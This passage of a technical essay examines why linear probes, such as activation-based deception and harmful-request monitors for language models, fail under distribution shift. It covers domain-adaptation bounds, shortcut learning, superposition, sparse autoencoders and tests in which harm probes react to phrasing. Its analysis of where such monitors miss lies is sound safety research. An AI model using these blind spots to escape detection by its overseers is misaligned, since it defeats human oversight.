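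ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target examples that h gets wrong, and λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. The remaining term is the H-delta-H divergence, which depends on how often two classifiers in the family disagree with each other. Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between a pair's disagreement rate on the source and its rate on the target. If the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 15%.

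The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

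Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

Like V-information, the divergence that Ben-David and colleagues use is relative to a family. They rejected a more obvious measure, which compares the probabilities of all possible sets of inputs under the two distributions, because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also includes differences that could never cause a classifier in the family to make an error.

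In the two-bit example, let the source be the sentences with b = 0 and the target those with b = 1. A linear classifier on a and b can get at most three of the four inputs right, so the best one has no errors on one half and a 50% error rate on the other, and λ is 0.5. With ab as an extra input, one linear rule is right everywhere and λ is 0. Half the divergence is 1 in both cases, the largest possible value, because the rules "never flag" and "flag if b = 1" always agree on the source and always disagree on the target.

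| Inputs to the linear probe | Training data | λ | Accuracy on b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | b = 0 only | 0.5 | 0% |
| a, b | both halves | 0.5 | 50% (guessing) |
| a, b, ab | b = 0 only | 0 | 0% |
| a, b, ab | both halves | 0 | 100% |

Adding ab as an input does not help a probe trained only on examples where b = 0. The product is 0 in all of them, so ab gets no weight, just as b gets none, and the probe still outputs a. To generalize, the probe needs both the capacity to represent the concept and training data in which b varies.

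With ab included, the bound on the target error of "copy a" is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which is also its actual error. The correct rule, a + b − 2ab, has no source errors either, so its bound is also 1, even though it makes no errors on the target. The bound depends on the classifier only through its source error, so it is the same for any two rules that fit the training data equally well, even when one is always right on the target and the other is always wrong.

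### Measuring the distance between settings

The divergence has one great practical attraction, which is that estimating it takes no labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues describe how to estimate such divergences: mix examples from both settings, train a classifier to tell which setting each one came from, and compute

d ≈ 2(1 − 2e)

where e is the classifier's error rate. If the classifier can only guess, e is 0.5 and the divergence is 0. If it never errs, the divergence is 2. Strictly, this gives a simpler divergence based on single classifiers. The one in the bound concerns disagreements between pairs of them, so a linear classifier only approximates it.

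As a guarantee, the bound is useless for most probes. With m unlabelled examples from each setting, it gains a further term that allows for sampling error:

4√[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m]

In this formula, d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. A linear probe on the 4,096 coordinates of OPT-6.7b has a VC dimension of 4,097. With 10,000 examples per setting, the extra term is about 11, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 260 million examples per setting.

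The estimate may still help rank settings by risk. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this on image models in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people understand, such as "yellow belly", then uses only those predictions to name the class, such as a species of bird. In the post-hoc version, researchers train linear concept probes on the activations of a frozen network, often with images from a separate dataset.

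Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. The task images showed one object each. They trained probes on four kinds of image and tested them on the task images:

| Training images | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy on task images | Cosine with the reference direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 0.97 |
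| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 0.57 |
| Visually unrelated patterns | 98% | 77% | 0.47 |

A cosine of 1 means that a probe's direction matches the one learned from the full, correctly labelled task data. The probes trained on unrelated patterns learned a substantially different direction, which could not be seen from their accuracy on images like those they were trained on. The probes in the second row had almost the right direction and still lost 30 points, so their thresholds were probably wrong.

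Across pairs of these four sources, the estimated divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the change in the probes' error from one source to the other. With bird photographs and a general image collection, the correlation was above 0.85. These results are encouraging because someone building a monitor could estimate the divergence from unlabelled transcripts. But four sources is a small sample, and if the calculation included pairs of a source with itself, they would raise the correlation because both measures are near zero for them. In the bird experiment, a concept's positive examples came from one dataset and its negative examples from the other. A probe could therefore separate them by recognizing the dataset, which would be easier when the datasets differed more. This could explain part of the correlation.

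Schmalwasser and colleagues also treat λ as negligible because a concept means the same thing in both settings. This doesn't follow for a linear probe, since λ is 0.5 in the two-bit example even though the labelling rule never changes. A low divergence suggests that a probe will generalize only if some single probe can do well in both settings, and checking that requires labels from both.

A newer bound replaces λ with something that researchers can estimate. In Chen and Xia (2026), *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, the calculation begins by pairing source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. (A small extra term spreads the pairing out and makes it unique.) That minimum is the covariate shift, S_cov. The average difference between the partners' labels is the concept shift, S_cpt. Then

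target error ≤ source error + A × S_cov + B × S_cpt

where A depends on how steeply the classifier's output and the loss can change, and B on how steeply the loss changes with the label. Both shifts have a definite value even when the two settings share no inputs.

In the two-bit example, each sentence without "not" pairs with the sentence that has b = 1 and the same a. The partners are a distance of 1 apart and always have opposite labels, so both shifts equal 1. This is pure covariate shift under the usual definition, but here it appears as the largest possible concept shift between neighbours. That fits the failure, since the probe gave each new sentence the label of its nearest training example. However, estimating S_cpt requires labelled target data.

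### A shortcut in two dimensions

To see which rule training produces when several fit the data, consider an activation with two coordinates, (t, 3s). The label t is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest reply. The variable s is a shortcut feature, such as an evasive tone, and is also +1 or −1. The factor of 3 makes the activation vary more with tone than with honesty. Suppose s = t throughout the training data, so that every lie is at (1, 3) and every honest reply is at (−1, −3).

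Any weights for which w₁ + 3w₂ is positive separate the two classes perfectly. A maximum-margin classifier picks the direction that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Here that direction is (1, 3), which puts the examples 3.16 from the boundary, compared with 1 for the direction (1, 0), which uses only t. The resulting score is t + 9s, so the shortcut s determines the prediction whenever it disagrees with the concept t.

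| Relation of s to t | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| s = t, as in training | 10t | 100% |
| s independent of t | 10t or −8t, equally often | 50% |
| s = −t | −8t | 0% |

Other common methods give the same direction. The averages of the two classes differ by (2, 6), and logistic regression started from zero moves along (1, 3) at every step. The first coordinate depends only on the concept, so a probe along (1, 0) would be right in all three rows. Of the directions that fit the training data, only about a fifth, those within 18.4 degrees of (1, 0), still classify correctly when s reverses.

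Suppose we now add one training example with s = −t to each class: a lie at (1, −3) and an honest reply at (−1, 3). A hard-margin classifier has to classify every training example correctly, so both w₁ + 3w₂ and w₁ − 3w₂ must be at least 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both constraints is (1, 0). These two examples are enough to remove the shortcut, even if the training set has thousands of examples with s = t.

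The difference-of-means probe responds far less to training examples that break the shortcut. Its direction is (1, 3m), where m is the average of s times t, and it classifies the reversed examples correctly only if 9m is less than 1. This requires more than 44% of the training examples in each class to break the shortcut.

### Why training prefers shortcuts

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two mechanisms that can lead a model to rely on a shortcut in tasks where the true features predict the label perfectly through a linear rule and the shortcut is sometimes wrong. Earlier theories don't explain this reliance, because they assume either that the true features predict the label only partly, so the shortcut adds information, or that the shortcut is simpler to learn.

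One cause is the number of examples on each side, which matters even in the four-point example above. There, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, approaches the maximum-margin direction (1, 0), but extremely slowly. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the majority determines the direction of the first steps, which put weight on the shortcut s. As the fit improves, the gradients shrink, and later steps are too small to remove that weight quickly. The shortcut's share of the score falls only in proportion to 1/ln(time).

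Suppose 99% of the examples have s = t, and training minimizes the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss. The shortcut's contribution to the score settles at ½ ln 99, or about 2.3, while the concept's contribution grows with the logarithm of training time. The shortcut contributes half as much as the concept after about 500 units of time (the number of steps times the step size), and a tenth as much after about 50 billion. After 500 units, the probe classifies all four kinds of example correctly, but it would make errors again in a new setting where the shortcut was more than twice as strong. Stopping early or penalizing large weights, both common in probe training, prevents the shortcut's share from shrinking further.

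Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a shortcut to each, which agreed with the label in the first copy and disagreed in the second. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. But networks trained on the unbalanced set were still less robust to changes in the shortcut, both for handwritten digits and for photographs of objects.

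The other mechanism is geometric. Real examples vary, and Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more of them. It can keep its weights small by using the shortcut for the majority and the true features only for the few examples that break the shortcut. Let W_all be the size of the smallest weights that separate all the training examples using the true features alone, and W_min the same for the examples that break the shortcut. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier lies between

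1 − 2√(W_min/W_all) and W_all/W_min − 1

If W_min is 4% of W_all, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut in a majority example, where it agreed with the label, then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so an example that had a margin of 1 is misclassified. As examples that break the shortcut become more numerous and varied, W_min approaches W_all and the weight has to approach zero. Variety matters because copies of one example leave W_min unchanged. Two counterexamples were enough in the four-point case only because all examples of the same kind were identical.

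Many different rules are especially likely to fit a probe's training data. With 600 training examples and 4,096 coordinates, the weights can change in at least 3,496 independent directions without changing any training score. Training that starts from zero, or that penalizes large weights, leaves the weights in those directions at zero. If part of what marks a lie appears only in settings missing from the training data, the probe gives it no weight, just as it gave none to ab.

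A shift can also lower accuracy when the training data has no visible shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog pictures blue and the rest green, independently of the label. When all the test pictures were green, a network's accuracy dropped by at least 20 points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which was too subtle to notice by looking at the pictures.

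### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails because of a shortcut may never have learned the true feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight. The final layer of an image classifier is a linear classifier on the activations below it, much like a probe. Replacing only that layer, as two groups did in 2022, can therefore distinguish the two cases.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks normally on data with a known shortcut. They then replaced the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a smaller set in which the shortcut did not predict the label. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern. The table gives average accuracy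 and accuracy in the worst-performing group, such as land birds over water.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land bird (Waterbirds) | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
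| Toxic comment or not (CivilComments) | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The lower layers had learned the true features reasonably well, but the last layer had weighted them badly. Average accuracy fell because it reflects the mix of examples in the training data, where the shortcut is usually right. Someone who chose between probes by in-distribution accuracy alone would therefore have kept the one that relied more on the shortcut and generalized worse.

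A harder test used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a less easily recognized image in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network relied entirely on the top half and got 0% of the worst group right. A new logistic regression on its activations still identified the bottom image with high accuracy when that image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it was much less accurate when the image was a car or a truck. If a shortcut is perfect and much easier than the true feature, the network may not learn the true feature well enough for any last layer to recover it.

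Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked a similar question about networks trained on several kinds of images and tested on another. They froze the network and trained a new linear layer on images from all the settings, including the test setting, but held out the images used for testing. This raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points over the best existing methods. Retraining the entire network on the same data rarely did much better. A single linear rule worked in both the old and new settings, which means λ in Ben-David's bound was small, but training on the old settings alone hadn't found that rule.

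Both remedies depend on data that a monitor may lack. Kirichenko and colleagues had to know the shortcut and label it to build a balanced set, although they cite a 2023 method by Qiu and colleagues that avoids this by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed labels from the test setting. To avoid needing these labels, they proposed rescaling each setting's activations to have a mean of zero and a standard spread in every direction before training a shared classifier. Unlabelled test data is then enough to adjust to a new setting without retraining. Rescaling would correct a uniform drift in a probe's scores, but if one setting contained more lies than another, removing the difference in means could remove part of the signal.

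Later evidence is less favourable to retraining the last layer. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied Kirichenko and colleagues' method to realistic medical data. The method could improve performance on the worst group, but the retrained classifier remained susceptible to shortcuts.

Kirichenko and colleagues' networks also differ from the ones that people probe for deception, because they had been trained to predict the same label that the new layer had to read. When Rosenfeld and colleagues gave their linear layer the features of a network with only general pretraining, access to the test setting no longer ensured good accuracy. Language models don't usually learn to label replies as deceptive, so their activations may be closer to those general features, and a linear rule that works across settings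 may not exist.

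## When more concepts are stored than there are dimensions

One reason such a rule may not exist is that a model may store more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Many researchers assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space and adds together the directions of all the concepts present in the text. In symbols, this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is

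y = Wz

where y is the activation, z lists how strongly each concept is present, and each column of the matrix W is the direction of one concept.

An activation with 4,096 coordinates can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and language probably involves far more concepts than that. Under a second hypothesis, superposition, models fit in the extra concepts by using directions that are not all at right angles. Infinitely many lists z then give the same activation y, so z can't be recovered from y without a further constraint. The usual constraint is sparsity, which means that any one text involves only a few of the concepts the model represents.

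### Three concepts in two dimensions

An appendix by Barin-Pacela and colleagues works out the smallest case, with three concepts, two dimensions and at most two concepts active at once. A version with simpler numbers gives concept 1 the direction (1, 0), concept 2 the direction (0, 1) and concept 3 the direction (−1, −1). The activation is then

y = (z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₃)

Each strength lies between 0 and 1, and the probe should flag an example when z₁ is above 0.5. The training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. The rule "flag if y₁ > 0.5" classifies every training example correctly.

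| Active concepts | Activation | Probe's reading, y₁ | True z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.9) and 2 (0.4), as in training | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 (0.4) and 3 (0.6), as in training | (−0.6, −0.2) | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 (0.9) and 3 (0.6), new | (0.3, −0.6) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Concept 3 lowers the probe's reading. This did no harm in training because concept 1 was absent whenever concept 3 was present. On the new pair, the reading is z₁ − z₃. If all strengths are equally likely, the probe misses three-quarters of the examples it should flag and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 62.5%. All the errors in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' version are also misses.

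The activation still determines z₁ exactly, as the largest of 0, y₁ and y₁ − y₂. The correct boundary is therefore the vertical line y₁ = 0.5 above the horizontal axis and the slanted line y₁ − y₂ = 0.5 below it. In the three-dimensional space of concepts, the boundary is the flat plane z₁ = 0.5, but it becomes bent when the three dimensions are compressed into two.

No straight line can do the same. The points (0.6, 0.9) and (−0.4, −1) both have z₁ = 0.6, but their midpoint, (0.1, −0.05), has z₁ = 0.15. A linear probe that flags both points must also flag their midpoint. Adding the missing pair to the training data could improve the probe but never make it perfect. As with the two bits and V-information, no single linear rule covers every pair of concepts, even though each pair has a perfect linear rule of its own.

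Part of the loss comes from the threshold. On the new pair the probe's AUROC is 0.85, and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0 would raise its accuracy to 75%. But the probe would then flag every example that pairs concept 1 with concept 2.

A change like this one, where familiar concepts appear in new combinations, is a compositional shift. Another example would be using a deception probe trained on lies about trivia and on honest computer code to detect when a model lies about code.

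### Encoding a concept and reading it back

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers have often treated as equivalent. Linear representation is the equation y = Wz. Linear accessibility means that for each concept i, some probe direction bᵢ gives a weighted sum of the activation close to zᵢ. Substituting the first into the second shows what such a probe actually measures:

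reading for concept i = the sum over all concepts j of zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the direction of concept j, and bᵢ · aⱼ is the amount that concept j adds to the reading when its strength is 1. For an accurate probe, this amount is about 1 when j is the concept being probed and near 0 otherwise. Contributions from other concepts are interference. In the small example, the three amounts are 1, 0 and −1, so concept 3 cancels the signal from concept 1 when the two are equally strong and outweighs it when concept 3 is stronger.

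The formula also shows that each probe only has to be nearly at right angles to the directions of the other concepts. The concept directions don't need to be at right angles to one another. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which they are all almost parallel and linear probes still read every concept accurately.

They then ask how many dimensions a model needs if someone is to recover all m concepts whenever any k of them are active. For nonlinear methods the answer comes from compressed sensing, a field of mathematics about reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. One such method considers every list z that would reproduce the activation and picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size. It needs on the order of

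k log(m/k)

dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need at least on the order of

(k²/log k) log(m/k)

and that k² log m is enough. The square arises because the interference from k active concepts can all push in the same direction. To keep the total error below ε, each concept may contribute no more than about ε/k, and the number of dimensions needed to keep overlaps below some level μ grows as 1/μ². The lower bound also holds when the concepts are simply present or absent and the probe only has to land on the correct side of a threshold.

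Barin-Pacela and colleagues put numbers into these formulas. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery takes about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. If those numbers describe real models, a language model could hold concepts that no set of linear probes can reliably read, even though it encodes them all linearly.

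### What one probe needs

These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. Garg and colleagues use a random construction to prove that k² log m is enough. That construction needs about 43,000 dimensions to guarantee errors below 0.5 when only 14 of a million concepts are active. The figures also depend heavily on k, which nobody knows for real activations. Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in k around log m, which is 14 for a million concepts. The two formulas then give about 160 and 830 dimensions, both below 4,096.

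The bounds are also stricter than a monitor requires, because they cover every concept and the worst possible combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixes one set of k active concepts and assumes that the concept directions are random. Positive and negative interference then mostly cancel, so the total grows roughly with √k and not with k. Without noise, every reading is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

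d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

This grows only linearly in k. It includes m because all m readings have to be right at once. For a monitor of a single concept, m can be replaced with 1. The table shows how many dimensions are needed for ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%.

| Concepts to read, out of a million | 100 active | 14 active |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15,300 | 2,140 |
| One | 4,240 | 590 |

For a monitor that has to detect one concept, then, superposition needn't rule out a linear probe in a model of ordinary size.

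The weak point of this argument is its assumption that concepts have random directions. Vompa acknowledges that real models may not satisfy this assumption and that the link to language models remains speculative. Concepts that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This overlap helps a probe for Christmas when the two occur together, but causes errors when a text is about Christmas in July. The direction for deception probably overlaps with those for related concepts too, such as fiction and persuasion.

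The 1% is also a probability over random layouts of the concepts. A trained model has only one layout, so a combination of concepts that interferes badly will do so every time it comes up. A monitor's misses would then cluster in particular kinds of conversation, where repeating the check would not catch them.

Vompa's probe also uses the concept's true direction. A real probe has to learn its direction from examples, and as the small example showed, nothing in training makes it avoid interference from a concept that was harmless in the training data.

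### Inferring all the concepts first

A different approach is to estimate the whole list z and train a probe on that. This takes a dictionary, which is an estimate of W, and a method of inference. Sparse inference looks, separately for each activation, for the list h that minimizes

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ × (the sum of the absolute values in h)

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of the activation, and the second penalizes using many concepts. A standard algorithm called FISTA starts with every entry at zero. It then adjusts all the entries to improve the reconstruction and shrinks them towards zero, repeating these two steps a hundred times or more.

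A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, replaces the search with a single pass through a small network. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies the latents by a dictionary to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both parts using many unlabeled activations. SAEs are popular with interpretability researchers because many latents seem to match recognizable concepts. But each latent in a standard SAE is a weighted sum followed by a simple cut-off, so it faces the same limits as a linear probe, as Vompa points out.

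Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared these methods on artificial activations, for which they knew the true dictionary. They used between 50 and 10,000 concepts. The task was again to tell whether z₁ was above 0.5. Concept 1 occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in the out-of-distribution test.

Given the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size, so superposition had not destroyed the information. When FISTA had to learn the dictionary too, it was 92% accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations, but it was less accurate than the probe with more concepts. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

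To test whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They matched each latent to its closest concept, then measured the correlation between the inferred and true strengths. The correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for a dictionary learned using FISTA. The SAE dictionaries had the wrong directions, which better inference couldn't correct. The main exception was the Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number of its largest latents. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, but this advantage disappeared with thousands of concepts.

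The encoders also generalized poorly. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an SAE a larger encoder in the three-concept case, it recovered the training combinations almost perfectly but misidentified every example of the new pair as one of the training pairs.

Some features of these experiments make the case against linear probes look stronger than it is. For 100 concepts with 10 active, the activations had 47 dimensions, just above the 46 that Barin-Pacela and colleagues' rule of thumb gives as the minimum for nonlinear recovery, so linear methods had very few dimensions to work with. A shortage of data may also partly explain the failures with many concepts. With 10,000 concepts, 10 active at a time and 5,000 training examples, each concept was active in only about five examples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that more data didn't help the SAEs, but their main test of this used 100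 concepts.

The results from Barin-Pacela and colleagues also show that a single concept is much easier to read. With 10,000 concepts, the linear readings had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true strengths, yet the reading for the one labelled concept still had an AUROC of about 0.93 on the new combinations. They present this as a case where a misleadingly good score hides a failure to recover the concepts. A monitor, though, mainly needs to rank examples by one concept. The remaining risk is a misplaced threshold, which AUROC can't reveal.

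### Results on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested the methods on two small language models, using eight text-classification datasets on subjects such as product reviews and people's occupations. The table gives average accuracy.

| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| FISTA with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

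FISTA scored highest on both models, but it beat the plain probe by less than 0.2 points. All these tests were in-distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text, so their explanation of why probes fail on new combinations remains untested on real language.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on Gemma-2-9B, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they selected the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those alone. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to overfit.

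To test whether this helped, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the five standard methods the practitioner could choose from slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when training examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, they didn't help when some labels were wrong. On eight datasets with covariate shift, such as the same task in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

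For one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the probe's eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific equipment. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the eight by relevance and kept only the best, AUROC on the shifted data rose by 0.024. The same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a second task. A short list of interpretable concepts can still contain shortcuts, but people can see and remove them.

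Other comparisons had similar results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in out-of-distribution prompts. Because of this and parallel work, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether SAE features and plain probes that detect when a model represents a question as answerable on one dataset also work on four others. Plain probes did better on the original dataset, but both approaches gave uneven results on the others.

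Researchers disagree about what the failures mean. In an online exchange about the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a flawless decomposition into concepts might not produce probes that generalize much better. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers built on a few sensible concepts generalize better, which there was never a strong reason to expect. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that such a clear gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because the SAEs were poor or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding about wrong dictionaries supports Nanda's first explanation.

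Neither explanation shows that linear probes generalize well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that plain probes usually beat SAE probes after a distribution shift, but both kinds could still do badly on an unfamiliar combination of concepts.

Better dictionaries may be possible. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, under the linear representation hypothesis and with a suitable level of sparsity, a small SAE recovers the most common concepts and a larger one adds rarer ones. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. Critics had described SAE latents as unstable, but in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% had a match in every larger SAE. A match shows only that a latent is stable, and two SAEs could share the same error. The theory also implies that an SAE trained on ordinary text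 would recover a rare concept such as strategic deception only when the SAE is large, if at all.

A learned dictionary may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents.

### Predicting errors from angles

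If concepts interfere with one another in real models, the models themselves should make mistakes on certain combinations. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict those mistakes without running the combinations. For a question such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", they took one activation from a prompt about the author of *1984* and another from a prompt about George Orwell's birth year. After subtracting the average activation for prompts of the same general type, they measured the angle between the two. For a set of n directions, their interference score is

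the maximum over i of (1/n) × the sum over j ≠ i of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

For two directions, the score is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they are perpendicular and 0.5 when they are parallel.

Lu and colleagues used only questions whose parts the model could answer separately. When they grouped the questions for Llama-3.2-3B by interference score, accuracy fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855. Two larger models showed a similar pattern. The score also helped predict which facts a model would get wrong in another language, when calculated from the English version of the fact and general text in that language. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B, which may store facts directly in Chinese. The pattern also held in small transformers trained from scratch on simple commands such as "jump twice", even after the researchers checked for other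 causes, including command length and how often the parts of a command had occurred together.

These results suggest that overlap causes errors in practice, even though compressed sensing shows that perfect recovery is possible in principle. The evidence from the larger models is correlational, and two similar ideas might be hard to combine for reasons unrelated to the angle between them. Lu and colleagues also measured the errors of models, not of probes. For a probe, the relevant angle in Garg and colleagues' formula is between the probe's direction and the direction of each concept that was missing from its positive training examples. A researcher who could estimate those concept directions could check for interference before using the probe, without labelled lies from the new setting.

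## Controlled tests of what probes learn instead of the concept

A more direct way to find out what a probe responds to is to change one property of the text, keep the rest the same, and see whether the probe's classification changes. Probes for harmful requests suit this test well because the standard collections of harmful and harmless requests come from different authors and differ in much more than harm.

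### Removing the harm but keeping the phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained maximum-margin classifiers as probes on the final-layer activations of seven open models, taken at the last token of each request. Each training set combined one collection of harmless requests with one collection of harmful ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same two collections.

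They then took probes trained on harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset and harmful requests from one of two other datasets, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. One probe for Gemma-3-27b flagged none of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 1.2% of those in AdvBench. No probe for any model flagged more than 43.4% of the harmful requests in either dataset.

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe flags. A probe with too high a threshold scores 0% even if it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one. The third collection, Dolly, contains only harmless requests, and the probes classified 79% to 95% of them correctly. Balanced accuracy on Dolly and either harmful collection was between 45% and 64%, so the probes were close to chance at their learned thresholds. Their ranking of requests may still have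 been better than chance. The Gemma probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, which is compatible with any AUROC up to 0.90.

The choice of training data may explain why the probes missed so much. Alpaca consists mainly of instructions, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", while the harmful training examples were mostly questions. AdvBench's harmful requests are also instructions, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify most of them as harmless.

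To test the role of phrasing directly, Wang and colleagues trained new probes on AdvBench and other collections of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes should classify these new versions as harmless. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions. The table gives the probes' accuracy on AdvBench.

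| Model | Original requests | Harm removed | Harm removed, then rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Gemma probe flagged about three-quarters of the requests after the harm was removed, but only about a sixth after the wording was changed too. Both versions were harmless, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. The training data contained no harmless requests phrased like AdvBench, so, as with the two-dimensional shortcut, nothing in training penalized a probe for relying on phrasing.

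The probes may still have responded partly to harm, since removing it may have lowered their scores without taking most of them below the threshold. Some of the replacements were also strange. GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that resembled the harmful ones, with "lauder clothes" as an example substitute for "launder money", and a model may represent such a phrase much like the original.

The recovery after rephrasing is also ambiguous, because a probe that labels all unfamiliar text harmless would get the rephrased requests right without detecting harm. Rephrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would help separate the two explanations, since a probe that detected harm would still flag them.

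Individual words also affected the probes' results. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts in which harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, use the same alarming words as harmful ones. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions.

Changing the layer or the type of probe made little difference. Probes trained on requests from Alpaca and a collection of harmful questions were only 23% to 46% accurate on AdvBench, whether they used the first, middle or last layer. The first-layer probes had still been 94% to 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, although the model has barely begun to process the text at that layer. Logistic regression and a small neural network were also only 23% to 30% accurate on the requests with the harm removed.

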